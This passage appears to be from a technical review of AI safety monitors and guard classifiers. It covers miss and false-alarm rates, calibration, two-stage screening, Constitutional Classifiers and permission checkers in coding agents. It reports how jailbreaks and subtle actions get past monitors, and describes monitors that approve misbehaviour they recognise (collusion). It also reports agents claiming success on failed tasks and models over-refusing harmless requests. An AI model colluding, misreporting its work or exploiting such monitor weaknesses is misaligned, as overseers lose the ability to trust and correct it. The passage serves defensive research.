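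The balance shifts as monitors improve. The researchers knew which step was harmful in 974 of the attacks, so they could check whether the extractor had selected it.

| Monitor | Harmful step selected, no hints | Harmful step selected, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 65% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | 91% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 97% |
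| Qwen3.6-Flash | 94% | 97% |

Without hints, the two weakest monitors left the harmful step out of their selections in about a third of the attacks, and the three strongest did so in fewer than a tenth. The extractor had to submit at least ten steps, so it could include the harmful one without suspecting it. The weak monitors' evaluators therefore probably recognised fewer attacks than these shares suggest.

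The stronger monitors mostly failed after selecting the harmful step. With hints, Qwen3.6-Flash selected that step in 97% of attacks but caught only 52% of attacks. In at least about 45% of attacks, then, the evaluator received the harmful step and still gave a score below the threshold. Hints made detection failures much rarer across the six monitors, and the more capable the monitor, the fewer remained. But only 24% of the original detection failures became catches, and many of the rest became rationalizations or calibration failures.

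A better evaluator helped much more than a better extractor in the two-stage experiment because the hints had already raised GPT-4.1-mini's selection rate from 67% to 91%, which left a stronger extractor little to add. Without hints, a better extractor might matter more, although the researchers note that earlier work also found most of the benefit came from the evaluator.

Changing the threshold affects the two kinds of miss differently. If a monitor never notices the harmful step, it scores the run about the same as a harmless one, so lowering the threshold catches that run only by flagging harmless runs at nearly the same rate. Without hints, the weakest monitors' catch rates levelled off early as the permitted false-alarm rate rose. Hints removed this plateau, which suggests that unnoticed attacks had caused it.

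A calibration failure gives developers more information to work with, because the monitor has written down what is wrong. The attack escapes because some harmless runs score at least as high. Lowering every score by 20 points would not change the misses, because the threshold would drop by the same amount. The monitor has to learn to rank a real attack above an honest mistake that touches the same sensitive files. A model that does this better could also raise fewer false alarms at a fixed threshold.

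Advice about judgement seems to help only monitors that can use it. In another test, a separate model added sceptical notes to the hints, explaining why an action might be less innocent than it looked. GPT-5.4-mini's miss rate fell from 57% to 40%, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 82% to 86%, although its AUROC improved slightly, from 0.68 to 0.71. That rise is small enough to be chance, but the weaker monitor clearly did not benefit as much as the stronger one. Neutrally worded notes reduced GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate to 69%.

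## Calibration and the setting of thresholds

Comparing monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate assumes that someone can set each threshold correctly. Many guards report a probability that an item is unsafe, and an operator might set the threshold directly on that probability, for example by blocking everything above 90%. This works as intended only if the probabilities are accurate on the operator's own traffic.

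### Calibration is different from separation

If a guard is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the verdicts:

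ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts. It is 98% confident in 800 of them, but only 88% of those are right. It is 70% confident in the other 200, and 65% of those are right. The guard is overconfident in both bins, and its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%.

A guard can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every harmful prompt a 60% chance of being unsafe and every harmless prompt 40%, it makes no errors at a threshold of 50% and has an AUROC of 1. But its ECE is 40%, because it is always right with only 60% confidence. Conversely, if one prompt in ten is harmful and a guard gives every prompt a 10% chance of being unsafe, its ECE is zero but it catches no harmful prompts at the 50% threshold.

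Real guards show a milder version of this. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. It ranks items about as well as the smallest Qwen3Guard. Both average 92.7% for area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. But LLaDA-Guard's average ECE is 8.8%, compared with 16.6% for Qwen3Guard.

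### The 2024 study of nine guards

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public test sets. Six of the guards could classify prompts, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for Ai2's WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, the average ECE of the nine guards ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards were clearly overconfident, and most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

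The six guards were much worse calibrated on a set of jailbreak prompts than on the ordinary prompt sets, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 51% compared with 21%. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on the jailbreak prompts despite an F1 of 92.8%. On the responses to those prompts, the average ECE was about 20%, no worse than on ordinary responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

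Newer versions of Llama Guard were better calibrated on prompts, with ECE falling from 28.5% to 22.9% and then 16.1%. On responses, ECE rose slightly, from 22.7% to 24.0%. The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because eight of the nine guards have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Why one temperature cannot improve detection

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the probabilities without retraining the guards. One method was temperature scaling, which makes overconfident scores less extreme. A guard computes one number for "safe" and another for "unsafe". If L is the second minus the first, then

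probability of unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Temperature scaling divides every item's log-odds, L, by the same positive number T. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 50%. With T = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%, 90% becomes 75%, and 10% becomes 25%.

Dividing every L by T keeps the items in the same order, and the formula turns a higher L into a higher probability, so the scores keep that order too. AUROC depends only on the order, so it does not change. For any threshold on the old scores, there is a threshold on the new scores that flags exactly the same items. With T = 2, a threshold of 75% on the new scores flags the same items as 90% did on the old ones. The operator has the same choice of miss rates and false-alarm rates as before, so the trade-off between them is no better.

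The errors change only if the operator rescales the scores and keeps the same threshold. With T = 2 and a threshold of 90%, the guard flags only items that originally scored above 98.8%, so it misses more and raises fewer false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, it flags everything that originally scored above 1.2%, which has the opposite effect. At 50%, nothing changes, because an L of zero stays at zero.

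Temperature scaling improved calibration only slightly when Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on one test set of 450 prompts and applied it to the others. Average expected calibration error fell from 21.3% to 19.8% on responses and from 21.1% to 20.5% on prompts. In a further test, a temperature chosen on 100 examples resembling the target data worked better.

The other main method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard a blank input and treats any lean towards "safe" or "unsafe" as a bias to remove. Llama Guard 3 assigns a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the method divides its "safe" probabilities by 0.905 and its "unsafe" ones by 0.095. This also keeps the items in the same order, but it changes the verdicts, because an item now counts as unsafe if its original "unsafe" probability was above 9.5% instead of 50%.

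Calibration changed as one would expect from a lower threshold. On HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful, Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 8.8% to 4.5%. On OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, it rose from 13.9% to 28.3%. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by at most 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction lowers its threshold to 0.5%.

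Accurate probabilities are still useful for setting a threshold based on the relative harm of the two errors. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. An overconfident guard may give a disguised attack only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the attack goes unflagged. Calibration also matters when a small guard's uncertainty is used to decide whether to consult a larger one, as in a method tested in *SafeRoute* (2025). That method uses a fixed uncertainty cut-off, so changing the temperature changes how many items are sent to the larger guard.

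### Are larger guards better calibrated?

Few studies have measured calibration across sizes of the same guard. Lek and colleagues made the widest comparison, using seven test sets. One of these, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table shows average ECE and the false-alarm rate on PHTest at a threshold of 50%.

| Guard | Average ECE | False alarms on PHTest |
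|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.2% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 72% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard's calibration improves with size, but more than half of the gain between 0.6B and 8B comes from PHTest, which contains only harmless items. When a guard is usually confident on such a set, its expected calibration error (ECE) is close to its false-alarm rate, so the better calibration on PHTest mostly reflects fewer false alarms. Granite Guardian's calibration improves more, though its two sizes belong to different releases.

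ShieldGemma does not follow the pattern, since the 27B version is worse calibrated than the 9B. The 2B and 27B versions have an average F1 of only about 35% on the mixed test sets, which suggests they miss most harmful items at the 50% threshold. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but worse calibrated. It does especially badly on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, scoring 1.69 compared with Llama Guard 3's 0.47 (lower is better).

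*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of model size by training three sizes of Qwen3 in the same way. The guard uses the first few words of a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot's alternatives to those words, to predict whether the finished answer will be unsafe. After five tokens, its ECE was 4.1% at 0.6B, 3.0% at 4B and 2.3% at 8B. After 20 tokens, the figures were 3.8%, 1.5% and 1.4%.

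This supports the idea that larger guards are better calibrated when their training is the same. However, the researchers compared the predictions with labels from a separate judge model, not from humans. They had the chatbot finish each answer 16 times and used the share that the judge called unsafe. A guard could match that share closely and still inherit the judge's mistakes.

The same researchers tested much more capable general-purpose models as judges of 1,000 finished responses, half of which the dataset labels as safe. GPT-5 caught 99.6% of the unsafe responses but flagged 41% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost the same. Huang and colleagues' own trained judge caught 94.4% and flagged 5.8%. The two-bell-curve model gives a separation of about 2.9 for GPT-5 and 3.2 for the trained judge, so most of GPT-5's extra false alarms come from a stricter threshold than the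 dataset's labels imply. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, the model predicts that GPT-5 would miss about 10% of the unsafe responses. GPT-5 gave verdicts without probabilities, so the test doesn't show how well calibrated it is.

### Reasoning can make errors more confident

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning before a verdict helps when false alarms must be rare. They trained Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and used the probability of the word "Unsafe" as its score, measured either immediately or after the model had reasoned. Reasoning raised accuracy, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

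To find out why, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. The classifier gave one safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of the reasoning and 99% by the end. The average score of the false alarms also rose steadily during the reasoning. They ended up with scores as high as those of real attacks, so raising the threshold to remove false alarms also made the classifier miss many attacks.

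Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because the problem is the order of the highest-scoring items and scaling leaves that order unchanged. The two-bell-curve model also fails to predict it. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which implies that the curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With that separation, the model predicts that the classifier will miss 71% of unsafe items at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it actually missed 86%. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over nine test sets, but it still shows that a classifier's results at its default threshold can be a poor guide to its performance on a small audit budget.

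Averaging the scores from the two modes kept most of the benefits of each. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked less well than reading token probabilities, and on several test sets the stated confidence caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The evidence on reasoning and calibration is thin and mixed. Chegini and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning improved average calibration, and Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were often overconfident and sometimes became worse with deeper reasoning. The models in *Reasoning's Razor* date from 2025 or earlier, and none of these studies compares current frontier models as safety judges.

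### Thresholds that fail on new traffic

An operator can ignore the probabilities and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of known harmless traffic. This works even for badly calibrated guards, but only while new harmless traffic gets scores similar to those of the old traffic.

In the two-bell-curve model, if harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation after the operator has set a threshold for 1% false alarms, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%. If they rise by a full standard deviation, it rises to 9.2%. The same rise in scores multiplies the false-alarm rate by more when the threshold is stricter. A rise of one standard deviation increases a rate of 0.1% to 1.8%, so reviewers receive 18 times as many false alarms as they planned for.

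*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used real chat logs to test a monitor that looks for groups of accounts that may be working together to copy a provider's model. Thresholds were set once, on early weeks, to flag 1% of harmless weeks, but they flagged 12% of later harmless weeks. In larger populations that combined accounts from several weeks, false-alarm rates ran from 14% to 90%.

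Later weeks contained more extreme individual users, and the topics people asked about had drifted. Building artificial calibration data by resampling individual accounts also failed, because it broke up natural groups, such as students with the same homework. Setting thresholds from whole past weeks, each compared with the traffic just before it, worked better. With these thresholds, the three main detectors had false-alarm rates of 1.8% to 1.9% on 17 later weeks that Khilar had held out. Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the intended false-alarm rate.

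Replacing the chatbot may cause a similar problem for a guard that reads its answers. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. Each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 answers, so the individual figures are noisy, but the ECE of all nine guards varied widely between chatbots.

Like precision, a guard's probabilities depend on how common harmful items are. Suppose a guard is well calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, and it assigns an item a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one item in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic and nothing else changes, the odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A threshold of 90% then no longer means that nine in ten flagged items are harmful.

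### Strict and loose modes

Some developers offer a choice of thresholds. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for content that may be harmful in one setting and acceptable in another, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

To create the label, Qwen split its training data in two. On each half, it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, which made one stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked the items they disagreed on, which fall between the two models' thresholds, as controversial.

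The better mode depends on the test set. The 8B guard's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. Qwen's headline average of 90.0% on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86%. To get the higher figure, an operator would need to know in advance which mode suits the traffic.

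For Qwen3Guard, the choice of mode can matter more than the model's size. In strict mode, going from 0.6B to 8B raises the English average from 84.7% to 86.2%, less than half the gain from picking the better mode for each set. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same increase in size raises the average score from 82.6 to 87.1 in loose mode but lowers it from 79.9 to 78.9 in strict mode.

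### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on false alarms without requiring accurate probabilities. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies one such method, Learn-then-Test, to an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its monitor tracks signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and phrases like "not working", and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold. It is designed to predict task failure, not to detect deliberate misbehaviour.

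To choose a threshold, the researchers tested candidates on successful runs that they had not used to build the monitor. They started with the highest candidate and checked whether the data ruled out a false-alarm rate above the chosen limit, then moved to the next lower one until a candidate failed. The last threshold to pass keeps the actual false-alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence. With a limit of 10%, the measured false-alarm rate was 6.6%, and the monitor caught 42% of the failures.

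The guarantee does not cover misses. An alarm that went off at random in 10% of runs could satisfy the same limit and would catch only 10% of failures. Kumar and colleagues compared their monitor with a simple count of the agent's output tokens. At the same 10% limit, the token count caught 34% of failures and their monitor caught 41%. At a 20% limit, the figures were 38% and 56%.

A low limit on the false alarm rate also requires a lot of harmless data. Even if a threshold produces no false alarms in n independent calibration runs, those runs establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most α only if (1 − α)^n is at most 0.05. That takes 29 runs for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%, which may be needed when attacks are rare.

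The method also assumes that future harmless runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Kumar and colleagues say that operators must recalibrate when that distribution changes. Khilar's final thresholds relied on a similar assumption that future weeks would resemble past ones. Their false-alarm rates were nearly twice the intended 1%, although 17 weeks are too few to measure such a small rate precisely.

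## Deployed classifiers and two-stage screening

Developers can measure false alarms on real traffic, but they have to estimate misses from attacks they already know about. They report that both errors fell from one version to the next. But they changed several things at once, and the clearest gains came from giving classifiers more information rather than from using a more capable model.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

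Constitutional Classifiers guard Anthropic's Claude chatbots against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A language model writes their training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the chatbot wrote it.

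The researchers built a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and set its thresholds to favour catching attacks. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, paid attackers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74% and let fewer of the recorded attacks through. The researchers expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and added more varied training examples. They also switched to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, so a more capable base model cannot explain the gain. The comparison slightly favours the new version, because the attackers designed their attacks against the old one.

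The version that the researchers proposed for deployment in January 2025 used a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

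Sharma and colleagues capped false alarms on several sets of harmless prompts, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. They also compared classifiers of five sizes, trained on the same amount of data, at fixed false-alarm rates. The larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. This is good evidence that size helps, but because the comparison fixed the false-alarm rates, it could only show a reduction in misses.

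*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next generation of classifiers flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the two figures come from different constitutions, chatbots and samples of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own copy of the earlier design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

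The table compares the four tested designs. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious breaches in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
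| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusals include any real attacks that the system blocked, so the false-alarm rates are slightly lower still.

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. Refusals and the rate of serious breaches both fell by about half compared with the earlier design, although the researchers had set both designs to refuse 0.1% of the same public collection of chats. The extra context is the main difference between the two designs. Model capability may also have contributed, because the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the answers, while the earlier design used a smaller model.

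In the two-stage design, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Costs fell sharply, but neither error rate changed much. The newer model may not have helped, or the weaker first stage may have cancelled out its benefit.

The final design replaced the first stage with a probe on the chatbot's own activations, which takes almost no extra compute to run. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system averaged the probe's score with the classifier's. This cut the whole system's compute to about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's. Breaches became rarer, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%.

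Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's seems to help because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with refusals of public chats held at 0.1%, combining a probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. The two classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

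The breach counts are so small that, even if the final design were no better than the earlier one, there would be about a 15% chance of a gap this large in its favour. The three later designs together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But the researchers changed the rewards and half of the forbidden questions between tests, which may also have affected the breach rates. The final design may also be vulnerable to methods that nobody tried in the more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it.

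### How two stages change the two errors

Suppose 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful. The first stage flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage screens only those flagged exchanges, and of these it flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by stage one | 95 | 49,995 |
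| Blocked after stage two | 90 | 500 |

If the second classifier ran alone on all the traffic, it would catch 95 harmful items and block 9,999 harmless ones. Adding the first stage misses about five of those harmful items but removes 95% of the false alarms, and the second classifier processes only 5% of the traffic. The share of blocked items that are harmful rises from about 1% to 15%.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two stages, and a₁ and a₂ their false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent, then

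overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

overall false-alarm rate = a₁ × a₂

The two stages' miss rates nearly add up, because the second stage never receives the five harmful items that the first stage missed, and even a perfect second classifier could not recover them. The false-alarm rates multiply, because the second stage corrects 99% of the first stage's false alarms. A low miss rate therefore matters much more than a low false-alarm rate in a first-stage monitor.

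Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, and this matters most for false alarms. If the 1% of harmless items that the second classifier wrongly flags all lie within the 5% that the first wrongly flags, the system blocks 9,999 harmless items instead of 500. Overlapping misses help, because if the second classifier misses only items that the first also misses, the system misses five harmful items instead of ten.

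Anthropic's final design behaves much like the example. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage released about 99% of what it received.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the same model runs both stages with different instructions. Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. Most of the system's misses on real dangerous actions came from the second stage, unlike in the example, where the two stages contribute about equally. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

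In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. False alarms do less damage here than in a chatbot, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task.

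OpenAI also uses two tiers to monitor conversations about biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that decides only whether the content concerns biology, followed by one that uses more compute to examine anything that does. The first tier's task is easier, but it will send many harmless biology questions to the second.

### Which items need the larger guard

A two-stage system of this kind sends whatever looks suspicious to the second stage. *SafeRoute* instead sends a larger guard the items that the small guard is likely to get wrong, including some that it would have passed as safe. The researchers trained a router to predict, from the small guard's internal features, when the small guard would be wrong and the larger one right.

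With Llama Guard 3 1B as the small guard and the 8B version as the large one, only 5.1% of the WildGuardMix test set needed the larger guard. A perfect router would reach an F1 of 81%, compared with 67% for the small guard and 71% for the large one. It would beat even the large guard because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. Routing by the small guard's uncertainty worked less well, because that uncertainty does not indicate whether the larger guard would do better.

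The researchers also tried Granite Guardian 3 8B as the larger guard. The table gives the error rates of all three guards, calculated from the published precision, catch rates and numbers of items.

| Test set | Llama Guard 1B: misses / false alarms | Llama Guard 8B: misses / false alarms | Granite Guardian 8B: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 31% / 12% | 34% / 4% | 8% / 24% |
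| ToxicChat | 43% / 14% | 49% / 4% | 14% / 9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 20% / 26% | 21% / 10% | 10% / 25% |
| WildGuardMix | 35% / 6% | 38% / 3% | 27% / 4% |
| XSTest | 18% / 2% | 15% / 1% | 19% / 2% |
| HarmBench | 15% / 27% | 12% / 17% | 21% / 12% |

The small guard makes more errors than the 8B version of Llama Guard, and the extra errors are mainly false alarms. It raises more false alarms on all six test sets and misses slightly fewer harmful items on four. Compared with Granite Guardian, it misses more harmful items on four of the six sets, while the difference in false alarms varies by set.

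A two-stage system that forwards only flagged items would suit the two Llama Guards, since the larger one could correct the smaller one's false alarms. It would lose much of Granite Guardian's benefit, because the small guard would pass many of the extra harmful items that Granite catches. A router can still forward those items. When SafeRoute combined the two Llama Guards on WildGuardMix, its false-alarm rate was about 2%, lower than either guard's, and it missed 36% of harmful items.

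### Stronger models in deployed permission checkers

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying only capability in real products. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they tested the classifiers that approve or block commands in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents did routine jobs such as deleting old files, and the benchmark defined which files or other objects each agent was allowed to change.

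The researchers recorded the agents' commands and sent the same approval requests to a stronger model from the same developer. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, declined to judge any of the 197 actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

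Giving the checkers better information helped far more. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that it must leave colleagues' files alone. Yang and colleagues added the rules to each request in one sentence and submitted the same actions to the original checkers again.

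| Product | Misses, original request | False alarms, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 29% | 20% | 2% |

All three checkers had separations near zero with the original requests, so they did no better than chance. With the rules stated, the separations rose to between about 2.5 and 3.5. This is a best case, because the added sentences contained the rules the benchmark used to label the actions. The samples are also small, and Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs with the same model.

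Capability may matter more once the checker has the information it needs. In another test, nine models judged the same actions using the same procedure. When the rules were stated, GPT-5.6 Luna still blocked 38% of authorised actions, compared with an average of 9% across all settings.

### Refusals by chat models

Even without a separate classifier, chat models refuse some requests and make the same two errors. *OR-Bench* (2024) introduced 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, along with 600 toxic prompts, and tested 32 models from eight families. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

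Differences in threshold alone could produce this pattern, so it does not mean that a safer model has to refuse more harmless requests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones, in a test of difficult requests from real traffic and human attackers.

That result is consistent with the idea that more capable models can reduce both errors, but GPT-6 Astra may also have had better safety training. Comparing a small and a large model of the same generation, with the same safety training, would be a better test of whether capability makes the difference.

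Refusal rates have also become harder to interpret. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes training models to make their answers safe instead of simply deciding whether to refuse. A model trained this way might explain in general terms how a disease spreads and leave out details that could help someone cause an outbreak. Its refusal rate could fall even if it were no better at recognising harmful requests.

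### Misses that nobody counts

In the two-stage example, reviewers could read all 590 blocked items and count the false alarms exactly. But the ten harmful items that got through would be among nearly a million others. Reviewers would have to read about 259,000 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Developers therefore estimate miss rates from harmful items that somebody noticed. Anthropic collected its 52 real dangerous actions from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If the actions nobody noticed are also harder for a classifier to spot, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

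*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples of easily overlooked harm. In one, a user asks the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrites part of the source code. In the other, a command that updates a database also deletes three of its tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, which were exactly what the users had asked for.

The same problem affects one of Anthropic's comparisons between auto mode and manual approval by users. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. But the company examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so both figures exclude harm that those systems missed. Users may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

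Planting harmful items avoids this problem, because the researchers know how many there are. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers became less careful as they saw more requests, blocking about 17% early in a session but 5% after 50 or more. But auto mode would probably miss more than 11% of subtler commands, because the planted ones were clearly dangerous.

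Paid attackers can find subtler weaknesses, but their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic opened its 2025 classifiers to the public for a week. Nobody got through all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. For the two-stage design, the company's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability.

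User complaints can help identify harmless requests that a classifier blocked, but not misses that nobody has noticed.

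## Choosing a weaker trusted monitor

A more capable monitor usually separates harmful items from harmless ones better. The usual reason to choose a weaker one is that the most capable monitor available is the monitored model itself or a closely related model. Such a monitor might detect an attack and not report it, and greater capability would not reduce misses of that kind.

### Misses from unwillingness

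A monitor can recognise misbehaviour and still approve it. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues found this in models they had trained to do so (*Model Organisms of Collusion*, 2026).

A model can also rate its own work too favorably without having a hidden goal. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026), ten models rated the same actions twice, once as text from the user in a fresh conversation and once as the model's own earlier turn. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In a test on code the model had written, the AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

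The bias was weaker or absent when the model had not written the action itself, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may miss it. But the remedy is simple, because the same model judged its own patches well in a fresh conversation. The finding is a reason to keep the monitor's conversation separate from the agent's, not to use a weaker model.

Asking an agent to report its own failures can't replace a monitor. Kumar and colleagues compared two agents on 361 desktop tasks. The weaker agent failed 248 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent failed 71, claimed success on 64 of those and never declared failure. The agents were different models, so their training may explain the contrast better than their capability does.

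### Shared blind spots

Even a monitor with no reason to hide anything may miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer.

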